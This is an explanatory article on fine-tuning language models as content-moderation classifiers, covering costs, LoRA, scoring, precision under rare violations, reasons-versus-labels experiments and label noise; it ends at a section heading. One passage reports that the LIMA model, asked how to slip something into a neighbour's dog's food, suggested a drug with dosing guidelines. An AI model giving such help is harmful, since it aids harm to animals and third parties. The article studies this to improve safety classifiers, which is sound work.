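# Fine-tuning language models to classify content: data requirements and failure modes

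## How a language model is fine-tuned to classify content

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on inputs paired with the outputs it should give. If the outputs are labels from a short fixed list, the model becomes a classifier. Much of the published work on this concerns content moderation, which means finding posts, images or chatbot replies that break the law or a service's rules, and acting on them. The European Union's Digital Services Act includes demotion, demonetisation, removal and account suspension among the possible actions (quoted in Wisniak, 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*).

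The classifier only reads an item and returns a label, which a human reviewer or an automatic rule then acts on. The right label depends on a policy, the written rules that define a violation, and a policy's exceptions matter as much as its prohibitions. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether prompts, replies or posts are unsafe. They use a taxonomy of six harm categories. The sexual content category covers lewd and graphic material but allows medical terms and sex education, a distinction that a blacklist of words cannot make.

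### Why platforms train their own models

An alternative to fine-tuning is to paste the policy into the prompt of a large general model and ask whether the post violates it. This needs no collected labels, and changing the rules only requires editing the prompt. But it becomes expensive at high volume. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) describes systems that moderate billions of items a day in 25 languages, in real time. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) say in *CoPE* that a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, costs cents per call, which they consider prohibitive at that scale.

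Newer prices lead to much the same conclusion. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran several models over 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky with the policy in the prompt. One run cost $17 to $63 with a GPT-5.6 model and $26 to $49 with a Gemini 3.5 model, or 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post, and the cost rose with the amount of policy text. Bluesky is a small network, but labelling all 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from it over ten months would cost roughly $5 million to $18 million at those rates.

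Chakrabarti and colleagues hold that a model must respond within 100 milliseconds to filter posts before they appear. Their own 9-billion-parameter model, built for efficiency, takes just under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, so even a small model may miss that limit. The benchmark paper *GMP* (2026) suggests a compromise in which mid-sized models handle most routine traffic and expensive models process only part of it.

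Privacy is a separate objection to outside cloud services. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* (2023), Ma, Zhang and colleagues from Tencent and Tianjin University argue that a company cannot use such services to check large volumes of private data. They add that regulation may forbid this, and that a general model may lack knowledge of the field.

Platforms also set their own content rules, so one may remove a post that another allows. Majumdar and colleagues counted the words in four platforms' policies and found 3,014 at Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta. A company with its own labelled decisions can train a model on them to apply its rules as it does in practice, including unwritten enforcement habits.

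Training is still expensive. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's process in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then take a couple of months to learn to match it, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. The money buys accuracy as well as speed. In *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its model, which reasons from whatever policy the user supplies. This deserves some weight because developers rarely volunteer such limitations of their own products.

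### The prompt and the label

Liu and colleagues build the input by joining an instruction describing the task, the policy and the content, in that order. The output is a label, in the simplest case "violation" or "no violation". The content field can hold more than the post. Meta's sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, because a sentence that looks harmless alone may look different beside the account's other activity.

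The prompt for ShieldGemma, for example, begins by giving the model the role of a policy expert. It then includes the user's message, one principle (such as a ban on content that promotes hate based on traits like race or religion) and a question about whether the message violates that principle. The developers train the model to answer with the single word "Yes" or "No". To judge a chatbot's reply, they reword the principle to cover what the chatbot may generate and keep the user's message as context. Each harm type has its own policy text, and the overall verdict is based on the highest probability of a violation across the harm types.

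Some developers reduce the policy to a question. The 3-billion-parameter guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026) receives an instruction that sets the strictness, along with a yes/no question and the document. The correct label depends on the question as well as the content. In one training example, the question is whether a response promotes physical violence. The document contains a user's request for help with making a weapon at home and the assistant's refusal, so the label is "no". If the question had been about the user's request, the label might well have been "yes".

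A classifier can also be trained without being given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this as the traditional approach, in which the classifier has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but when the policy changes, the developers have no text to edit and must label new examples and train again.

### The training loss and the weights it changes

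A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer. Let x stand for the whole prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the answer given the prompt:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

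*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum to maximise over all training pairs. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, so the model is trained to predict the answer from the prompt but not to predict the prompt itself. This is still current practice. The experiments in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. A one-word answer contributes a single term to the sum. If the answer is a paragraph of reasons followed by a label, the label is one term among perhaps a hundred, and most of the training signal comes from the reasons.

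During training, the software repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the loss, calculates how each trainable weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Google's team used batches of 16 for 4,000 steps, so the model processed 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The training data came from 10,500 human-labelled examples, plus variants in which the team had swapped one identity term for another. The team kept the saved version that performed best on separate validation data.

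Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of the base model (the model before fine-tuning). It produces a new model of the same size for each task.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it learns a matrix B of size d × r and a matrix A of size r × k, where r is a small number called the rank, and the model computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

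GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, has matrices with 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million weights each. At rank 4, B and A together hold only 98,304. Memory use in training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A platform with a hundred policies could keep one base model and a hundred small adapters.

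Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that, on instruction-following and reasoning data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but performed worse once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Neither dataset was about moderation, but the argument also applies to moderation because a yes/no label conveys at most one bit of information. Ten thousand labels therefore contain at most ten thousand bits, which is very little to store in an adapter with millions of parameters.

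Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ even when their loss is equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. However, it is easy to set the rate too high. Of the 1,008 runs planned across nine base models for *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 970 ended with a lower validation loss than the untrained model. The other 38 were excluded, and all of them were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate.

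### From two logits to a score

A moderation team usually wants a number it can set a threshold on, and the model computes one before it writes any word. Its last layer produces a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *Shieldstral* applies it to just two tokens. With a for the logit of "yes" and b for the logit of "no", the score is

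s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose the logits are 2.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the post.

With the same probabilities, the loss over these two tokens is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 if "yes" is the correct label and −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70 if "no" is. Training adjusts the "yes" logit in proportion to the error, which is 0.18 upwards in the first case and 0.82 downwards in the second. A confident mistake therefore changes the weights much more than a confident correct answer. In training, *Shieldstral* computes the loss over the full vocabulary, which adds a little for any probability assigned to other tokens.

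*ShieldGemma* uses a similar formula with two adjustable constants. One is a temperature T, which divides the log-likelihoods before the exponentials. Setting T = 2 lowers the score in the example from 0.82 to 0.68 but does not change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.82 therefore does not by itself mean that the model is right 82% of the time. Agreement between a model's scores and its actual reliability is called calibration.

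### Measuring a classifier

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are in the content the classifier is applied to.

Take a classifier with 90% recall that also flags 5% of harmless posts, and run it on 10,000 posts from two sources:

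| | Live traffic, 2% harmful | Test set, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 5,000 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 180 | 4,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 490 | 250 |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

The classifier is the same in each column. On live traffic, nearly three of every four flags are wrong because there are so many harmless posts and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. Marking harmless content as a violation is called over-flagging, and a balanced test set hides most of its effect. Accuracy is an even less useful measure, since the classifier gets 94.9% of the live posts right, while a program that never flags anything gets 98%.

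Two per cent is a realistic figure. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of randomly sampled Bluesky posts unsafe, against 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's own system had already labelled. One model, Gemma 4, had a precision of 0.42 on the random posts and 0.87 on the labelled ones. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged under 3% of the harmless random posts and around three quarters of the harmless labelled posts, which Bluesky's system had also misjudged. Its precision was therefore about twice as high on the set where it was far worse at recognising harmless posts. The random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, so 0.42 is a rough estimate, but it is clear enough that precision was lower on the random posts.

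Some teams set a precision target first because users and reviewers notice when precision is low. R@P90 is the recall a classifier reaches at the threshold where its precision is 90%. In the live-traffic example, the team might raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 80 posts, 72 of them harmful. Precision is then 90%, and recall is 72 out of 200, so R@P90 is 0.36. Liu and colleagues report this measure for Meta's tasks.

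All these measures take the human labels as correct, so it matters how far people agree with one another. Rarity distorts that figure as well. Imagine that two labellers each mark 200 of 10,000 posts as harmful, and that only 100 posts appear on both lists. They agree on 98% of all posts, which sounds excellent, though each would reject half of the other's violations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

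κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961, so kappa is 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.813 on a set of Bluesky posts that the researchers had chosen to include many likely violations.

### OpenAI's 2022 classifier and the problem of rare violations

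If 2% of traffic is harmful, a random sample is a poor source of both training examples and flags. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in an earlier kind of moderation model. OpenAI started from a small GPT model and replaced its word-predicting output layer with eight small networks, called heads, that each score one harm category. The model cannot generate text, and it receives no policy text as input.

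To find more examples of rare content, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples for people to label. In each round, OpenAI used the model to score 500,000 samples from its own traffic, then picked about 2,000. It chose some at random, to keep some of the data representative of real traffic, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the samples chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random samples. For hateful threats the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from less than one example to about thirteen in a batch of 2,000.

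Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the team trained a separate model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the items where the prediction and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, the team sent all such items back for relabelling.

The same paper documents the main ways a classifier can do well in training and badly afterwards. One is overfitting, where the model learns patterns in the training examples that do not hold in new data. Markov and colleagues tested for it by deleting tokens from training examples until the model's score fell below 0.8, to see which words the prediction depended on. On average, the examples shrank from 722 characters to 16. In a few cases the remaining text was long and close to the original, which suggests that the model had memorised the example.

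A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the label in training but is not the reason for it. The model tended to label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. It also gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", likely because many of its hateful examples were tweets. The team estimated that about 97% of the words the deletion test isolated were unsafe. But a model can rely on the word "kill" and still misjudge a sentence warning that threats to kill immigrants lead to jail.

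Test data of the same kind as the training data is in-distribution. Data from another source, language or policy is out-of-distribution, and shortcuts tend to fail on it. OpenAI faced this problem because public research datasets contained mostly short texts from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while its customers sent much longer prompts. It measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. On customer prompts, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hateful content and 0.063 for self-harm. OpenAI then added 69,000 synthetic examples, many of which attached the same insult to a group of people in one sentence and to an object in another. This raised the score for hateful content to 0.551 but the score for self-harm only to 0.086. Adding another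 60,000 labelled examples from customer prompts raised the scores to 0.843 and 0.621. The amount of added data cannot by itself explain the last gain for self-harm, because the larger synthetic batch had barely changed that score.

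## Labels alone or labels with reasons in the Tencent experiments

A model trained only on labels can learn shortcuts. A possible remedy is to add explanations to the training data, so that the model has to give reasons for each decision. Ma and colleagues tried this at Tencent in 2023. The study is early and its models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about its two main claims: that training on labels alone makes a language model overfit badly, and that a model trained with reasons keeps most of the benefit when it no longer writes them out.

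### The data and the teacher

The team used about 14,500 human-labeled Chinese posts from company sources and public datasets. The posts fell into six categories: politically harmful content, pornography, violence, discrimination or insult, gambling, and harmless. To remove near-duplicates, the team converted each post to a vector, clustered the vectors within each category and kept one post per cluster. This left 1,200 training items and 250 test items per category. In the violence category, which started with only 1,472 posts, the filter removed just 22.

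The team then used GPT-4 as the teacher, the stronger model whose output the smaller one learns to imitate. They prompted it to analyse the post step by step, extract any harmful words and name the category. The prompt left out the human label because the team feared that a model given the answer would invent a justification for it. They used the label only afterwards, to find GPT-4's errors.

The team used LoRA to fine-tune two Chinese chat models as students, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, on four versions of the data. Setting A kept GPT-4's errors, so the students learned the wrong labels together with the arguments for them. Setting B left out the items GPT-4 got wrong. In setting C, the team told GPT-4 when its answer was wrong, asked once more and trained on the second answer, whether or not it was correct. Setting D did the same but left out the items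 GPT-4 still got wrong.

The table gives F1 on the Chinese test set and the mean F1 on three cross-lingual sets, which contain hate-speech data from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan.

| | 7B, Chinese | 7B, cross-lingual | 13B, Chinese | 13B, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| A: keep errors | 71.5 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 85.6 |
| B: reject errors | 76.3 | 85.3 | 76.2 | 84.7 |
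| C: recheck errors | 74.6 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 86.3 |
| D: recheck, then reject | 76.8 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 84.0 |

GPT-4 itself scored 72.3 on the Chinese test set and averaged 91.5 on the cross-lingual ones. Nearly doubling the student model's size made almost no difference on the Chinese data.

In setting A, the student performed much like its teacher, GPT-4. Both GPT-4 and the 7B student had a recall of 51.6% on political content, and the student's F1 was within 2.5 points of GPT-4's in every category. When the team discarded the training examples that GPT-4 had labelled wrongly, the student's F1 on political content rose from 59.2 to 69.0, the largest gain in any category. If GPT-4 did about as well on the training items as on the test items, this removed roughly a fifth of the data and nearly half of the political posts. The student still got better at recognising political violations, presumably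 because the discarded examples had the wrong labels.

The students in settings B to D beat GPT-4 on the Chinese data, but this is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4's prompt listed the names of the six categories without any rules, so it had to guess what Tencent considers politically harmful. The students learned something about that from the company's labels, if only through the choice of examples. (The scoring was generous to GPT-4 in another way: if OpenAI's own content filter blocked a harmful post, the team counted that as a correct detection.)

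### The model trained without reasons

For comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the models on posts paired only with the human label. On out-of-distribution data, the 13B version put every item in the same category. They call this severe overfitting and consider such a model unfit for deployment.

The Tencent researchers illustrate the problem with three harmless posts that the label-only model flagged and the model trained with reasons passed. The label-only model classified two of them as discrimination or insult. One was a report on a 1,500-metre swimming heat that mentions a black swimmer making a lot of splashes, and the other praised Malaysian Indians in Singapore for the number of languages they speak. The model classified the third post, a remark about a question that the writer's girlfriend never asks, as pornography.

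These look like shortcuts, and at least two of them seem to come from the training data. The insults in the training set came from COLD, a Chinese benchmark of comments about race, gender and region, so ethnic terms may have been common in that category and rare in the other five. Similarly, "all immigrants" appeared mostly in hateful examples in OpenAI's data.

The explanations that the other model wrote for these posts are less persuasive. All three begin with the same sentence, a verdict that the post contains no obvious politics, pornography, violence, discrimination, abuse or gambling. The description of the post comes afterward, so the model probably didn't use it to reach the verdict.

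That would fit the paper's other main finding. The team prompted the models from setting B to give only the label. The 7B model's score fell from 76.3 to 74.4, while the 13B model's rose from 76.2 to 76.8. The 13B model also did slightly better without reasons on all three cross-lingual sets. If this holds in general, a platform would pay for the reasons only once, during training, and could then run the model at the same cost as any other classifier.

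In the same experiment, the 13B model without fine-tuning scored 49.5 when it had to write reasons first and 64.1 when it gave the label directly. The reasons-first prompt therefore gave a weaker baseline, and fine-tuning added 27 points with that prompt and 13 with the other.

Reasons might matter more for content unlike the training data. The team tested this on chatbots' replies to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Some of the replies fell into categories absent from the training set. On privacy violations, the model scored 80 with reasons and 66 without them, and on illegal advice it scored 93 and 86. Reasons made no difference on internet fraud, and the model did better without them on insults, a category that was in the training set. Most of the scores are close to multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if each category had about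 fifteen replies, so a gap of 14 points could come from two replies.

### Other explanations for the gain

The experiments provide very little evidence against label-only training. The label-only model appears in a single chart and is missing from the main tables, so readers cannot see how it did on the Chinese test set or in each category. The measure is F1 in the chart's caption but recall on negative samples in the text. An appendix lists COLD's test set as out-of-distribution data, although the insults in the training data also came from COLD. A model that gives the same answer to every input may also have failed to train properly, for instance because the learning rate was too high.

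Even if the collapse is real, the comparison changes two things at once. The label-only model learns from human labels, while the others learn from both GPT-4's reasons and its judgements. GPT-4 was far better than any of the students on the cross-lingual sets, so imitating its judgements alone might make a student more robust. A label-only model trained on GPT-4's labels for the same items as setting B would separate the two effects, but the tables don't include one.

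The recheck step partly undoes the precaution of hiding the label. Its prompt tells GPT-4 that the classification result "is incorrect". If GPT-4 had called a post harmless, this implies that the post is harmful in some way, and GPT-4 has to find a harm to report. The team wanted to avoid such invented justifications. They limited the recheck to one round because they expected further pressure to make the answers worse. The recheck also looks only at the label, so a correct label with a bad argument passes. Ma and colleagues suggest testing the steps of each argument for contradictions but leave most of that to future work.

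Rejection has a different drawback in that it removes the items that are hardest for GPT-4, including those where the company's policy differs from how a general model would label them. Platforms train their own classifiers largely to handle such cases.

Cleaning the data may also have made the students worse elsewhere. Compared with setting A, the two settings that reject items lowered 11 of the 12 cross-lingual scores, by up to 3.1 points, whereas rechecking alone raised five of six. It seems more likely that the cleaned data taught the students to follow Tencent's judgement over GPT-4's general judgement, which suits the company's own posts but doesn't help on 4chan, than that the students missed the hard examples. Setting D discards fewer items than setting B and still does worse on average. Some of these differences may be noise, since there is only one score per setting.

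### Controlled comparisons since 2025

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, came much closer to a fair test. At NVIDIA, they fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same public safety dataset, WildGuardMix, with and without reasons. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, saw the true label before it wrote its explanation, so both models learned from the same labels. These are their F1 scores:

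| | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasons | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasons | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed training, reasons on | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Mixed training, reasons off | 0.847 | 0.855 |

On the standard tests, the label-only model was less than one point behind the model trained with reasons, and on prompts from WildGuardMix's own test set it was slightly ahead, at 0.885 against 0.882. The largest gain on prompts came on the moderation test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 classifier, where reasons raised F1 from 0.724 to 0.793. Reasons therefore helped most on data from another source, as the Tencent team had argued, but by much less than their chart suggests.

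The custom-policy tests give the model rules that may contradict those it saw in training, such as allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. Reasons raised F1 from 0.818 to 0.882 on the CoSA benchmark, but by only half a percentage point on the other benchmark, whose policies overlap more with the training data. Working through unfamiliar rules before applying them plausibly helps the model.

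This result depends on the base model, however. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, reasons added 2.3 points on the standard tests and only 0.3 on custom policies. The researchers say the trends persisted, and reasons did still help on both, but the advantage on custom policies, which was the main benefit of reasons in the Llama experiment, had almost disappeared.

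Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images in *GuardReasoner-VL*. They collected 123,000 texts, images and text-image pairs and had GPT-4o write the reasons. SFT with reasons again beat SFT without them, though the paper reports this comparison only as a chart. Training on the image data alone made the model worse on text, even with reasons included.

Like the NVIDIA team, they showed the teacher the true label and told it not to mention the label in its answer. This keeps every item in the dataset, including the difficult ones that Tencent threw away, but makes the teacher more likely to rationalise the label, which Tencent tried to prevent. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's explanations and found repetition, excessive length and open references to the true label. They then filtered the explanations with fixed rules and a second model, and regenerated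 the bad ones. Neither team tested hiding the label, so it is unclear which method produces better students.

Later teams also treat hard items as valuable. After supervised fine-tuning, the GuardReasoner-VL team ran the model four times on the training data and kept only the items it got wrong every time, for a further stage that trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning. Sreedhar and colleagues added extra copies to the training set of items their model got right in two or three of four attempts, and gained about half a point. They excluded items the model never got right because those labels might be wrong, a risk that also applies to GuardReasoner-VL's selection.

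### Dropping the reasons after training

The mixed-training rows in the table test Tencent's second claim. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model on half of the examples with reasons and half without, with a marker at the start of each prompt showing whether to give a reason. When prompted for a label alone, this model still scored higher than the model trained only on labels, by 1.5 points on the standard tests and one point on custom policies. For Gemma, the gain was 0.9 points on the standard tests and zero on custom policies.

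A much larger experiment found the opposite. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model at Ant Group on up to 811,897 items, with reasons by the Chinese model GLM-5.1. They tested it on 17 benchmarks with reasons switched off:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.856 |
| Reasons for every item | 0.828 |
| Reasons for half, at random | 0.840 |
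| Reasons for all borderline items and half of the rest | 0.860 |

Training with reasons throughout lowered the model's scores on all seven benchmarks for chatbot replies. The best mixture beat the version without reasons by only 0.4 points, which is too small a gain to rely on. The team attributes the decline to the model learning to rely on writing before it decides, when at deployment it has to decide immediately.

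Several differences might reconcile this with the NVIDIA result. NVIDIA's marker indicated which mode the model was in, which should reduce the mismatch. Ant Group's model also had a hundred times as many training examples as Tencent's, and with that many labels it may have had little left to learn from reasons. Ant Group's "no reasons" version was also trained to output the user's intent (normal, risky or attack) and the category of harm before the safety label. These outputs partly substitute for a written explanation, and adding the intent label alone had raised average F1 from 0.851 to 0.856.

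Training with reasons throughout improved only one of DT-Guard's ten prompt benchmark scores, raising F1 on OpenAI's moderation set from 0.768 to 0.813. NVIDIA's largest gain on prompts was also on this set.

When GLM-5.1 disagreed with a dataset's label and then gave inconsistent answers on repeated attempts, the Ant Group team marked the item as borderline and kept it. Tencent's method would have rejected many of these items, but they are the ones for which the best mixture always includes reasons.

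The finished model reached 0.878. Most of the later improvement came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of its own answers to the same item, one right and one wrong, to make the right one more likely. The answers included reasons, which may have contributed to this improvement, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

### The price of writing reasons out

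In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full reasons of about 300 tokens increased the average time per item by 171%, from a baseline of 19 milliseconds. One-sentence reasons of about 15 tokens increased it by 35%. The one-sentence reasons matched the full reasons on standard tests but lost much of the advantage on custom policies. A platform with one stable policy therefore gains little from full reasons.

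These times are averages over large batches on eight data-centre chips, and a single user waits much longer. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) measured 4.4 seconds and 289 tokens per query on one chip for an 8-billion-parameter guard model that writes its reasons. Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size that outputs only a verdict, took 0.11 seconds. The image model in *GuardReasoner-VL* writes about 210 tokens per item. A version trained to be brief writes 180 to 187 tokens and scores up to 1.1 F1 points lower.

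Two 2026 methods try to have the model reason without writing out its reasons. Sai and colleagues first train a model to write reasons, then replace them stage by stage with six hidden steps. In each hidden step, the model feeds its internal state, blended with an average of the most likely next words, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The final model had an F1 of 83.8, the same as the model that writes its reasons, and took 0.34 seconds per query.

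When they removed the hidden steps at deployment, F1 fell to 80.9, so the computation before the verdict had added about three points. They also report a lead of 8.2 points over Llama Guard 3, but that model had different training data. WildGuard, another model that outputs only labels, averages 82.5 on the same tests, 1.3 points behind their model.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, remove even the step-by-step hidden computation. Their teacher writes the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, then a comparison. The student replaces these three texts with 32 learned tokens at the end of the prompt, which it processes all in one pass. It is 19 times faster than the teacher on single queries and scored higher in six of nine combinations of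 training and test data.

Islam and colleagues soften Tencent's rejection rule. If the teacher's label is wrong, they don't train the student on the teacher's verdict and comparison, but they still train it on the two readings at a quarter of the usual weight. They also average the loss separately over the label and the other parts of the answer, so that the other tokens don't outweigh a label of one or two tokens.

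If an auditor wants an explanation, a second adapter can reconstruct the teacher's reasons from the student's internal state. This happens after the decision and doesn't influence it, so the explanation is what the teacher would probably have written, which may differ from what led the student to its decision.

Written reasons can also make a classifier harder to tune for a low false-positive rate. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) at Apple fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety data that included reasons. The model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasons at deployment. But with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless items, it found 13.8% of the harmful ones when it wrote reasons and 40.0% when it didn't.

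To find out why, the researchers interrupted models after each token of the explanation and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one false alarm, it rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the explanation. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%. The explanation pushes nearly every score close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones, so a stricter threshold can no longer separate confident mistakes from correct flags.

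If 200 of 10,000 posts were harmful, these rates would mean 98 false alarms with or without reasons, but the model without reasons would find 80 violations and the model with reasons would find 28. At the default threshold, the model with reasons would find 154 violations and wrongly flag about 1,500 harmless posts. On a related task, detecting unsupported claims in chatbot answers, Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores from both modes recovered most of the loss. Averaging requires running the model twice, once with the full explanation.

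## How many labels are needed and how good they must be

In the Tencent experiments, discarding the items that GPT-4 had mislabelled shrank the training set but produced a better classifier for the company's own posts. The general claim that a few excellent examples can replace many ordinary ones comes from research on chatbots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In tests on a smaller model, increasing the training data up to sixteenfold didn't improve the answers, while filtering the data for quality raised the answers' score by half a point on a six-point scale.

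LIMA argues that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. The thousand answers in LIMA's training set all demonstrate roughly the same helpful tone, so they teach the same lesson. A classifier, however, has to learn a decision boundary, the line between what it should flag and what it should pass, and each labelled post only shows where that line runs for similar posts. Examples of violent threats don't help it learn to distinguish sex education from pornography.

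Rare violations make it harder to collect enough labeled examples. If 2% of posts violate the policy, a random sample of 1,000 posts will contain about 20 violations, spread across all the policy's categories. A kind of violation that occurs once in 10,000 posts has about a 10% chance of appearing in that sample.

LIMA was weaker at this sort of judgement. Its training set included 13 malicious or toxic prompts with full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model suggested a drug and gave dosing guidelines.

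### Label errors when violations are rare

Suppose labellers are right 95% of the time and label 10,000 random posts, 200 of which are violations. They label 190 of the violations correctly and miss 10. They also mislabel 490 (5%) of the 9,800 harmless posts as violations. Of the 680 posts labelled as violations, 72% are harmless.

The same labellers do much better on a set with more violations in it:

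| Share of violations in 10,000 posts | 2% | 5% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations labelled correctly | 190 | 475 | 3,800 |
| Harmless posts labelled as violations | 490 | 475 | 300 |
| Share of violation labels that are wrong | 72% | 50% | 7% |

Even the set with 2% violations might produce a good classifier if the errors were completely random. A true violation would have a 95% chance of being labelled a violation, and a harmless post a 5% chance. With unlimited data, a model could learn to score the two groups near 0.95 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. In practice, the model has 190 correctly labelled violations to learn from and enough parameters to memorise the 490 harmless posts mislabelled as violations.

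Clustered errors are worse because more data doesn't remove them. If all 490 errors fell in a group of 700 news reports about violence, 70% of those reports would be mislabelled, and the model would learn to flag such reports. Shared biases among labellers can produce this pattern.

Noisy labels in the test set also make a classifier's measured scores wrong. Suppose a test set contains 200 real violations, but 680 posts are labeled as violations and only 190 of those are real. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 200 real violations, yet its measured recall would be 28% and its F1 0.43.

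*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), a study from Intel, compared random and clustered label errors. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter classifier called Laya on 2,818 short messages, mostly of the kind a company's support desk receives. For each message, Laya chooses among named options, such as the departments that could handle it. They replaced some of the training labels, either with a random other option or with the option that models trained on clean data most often confused with the right one.

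| Training labels replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | 79.4% |

At the same 20% error rate, the confusable errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the random ones. With confusable errors, training on the full set of 2,818 examples gave about the same accuracy as training on 564 clean examples, which reached 79.8%. Each noisy result comes from a single training run. It is also unclear from this design whether the drop occurred because the confused labels were similar or because all the errors in a class had the same wrong label.

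Random labeling errors also do serious harm when there are enough of them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped some of the labels on positive and negative reviews. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, fell from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% of labels flipped and to 57.7% with 40%, not far above guessing. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, still reached 85.1% at 40%. It scored higher at 30% than with clean labels, so small differences here mean little. Typing errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

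Neither experiment had a class as rare as violations are on most platforms. A finding that 10% random label noise does no harm on support tickets is therefore weak evidence that a moderation team can tolerate the same noise when it labels a random sample of its traffic.

### Google's selection loop

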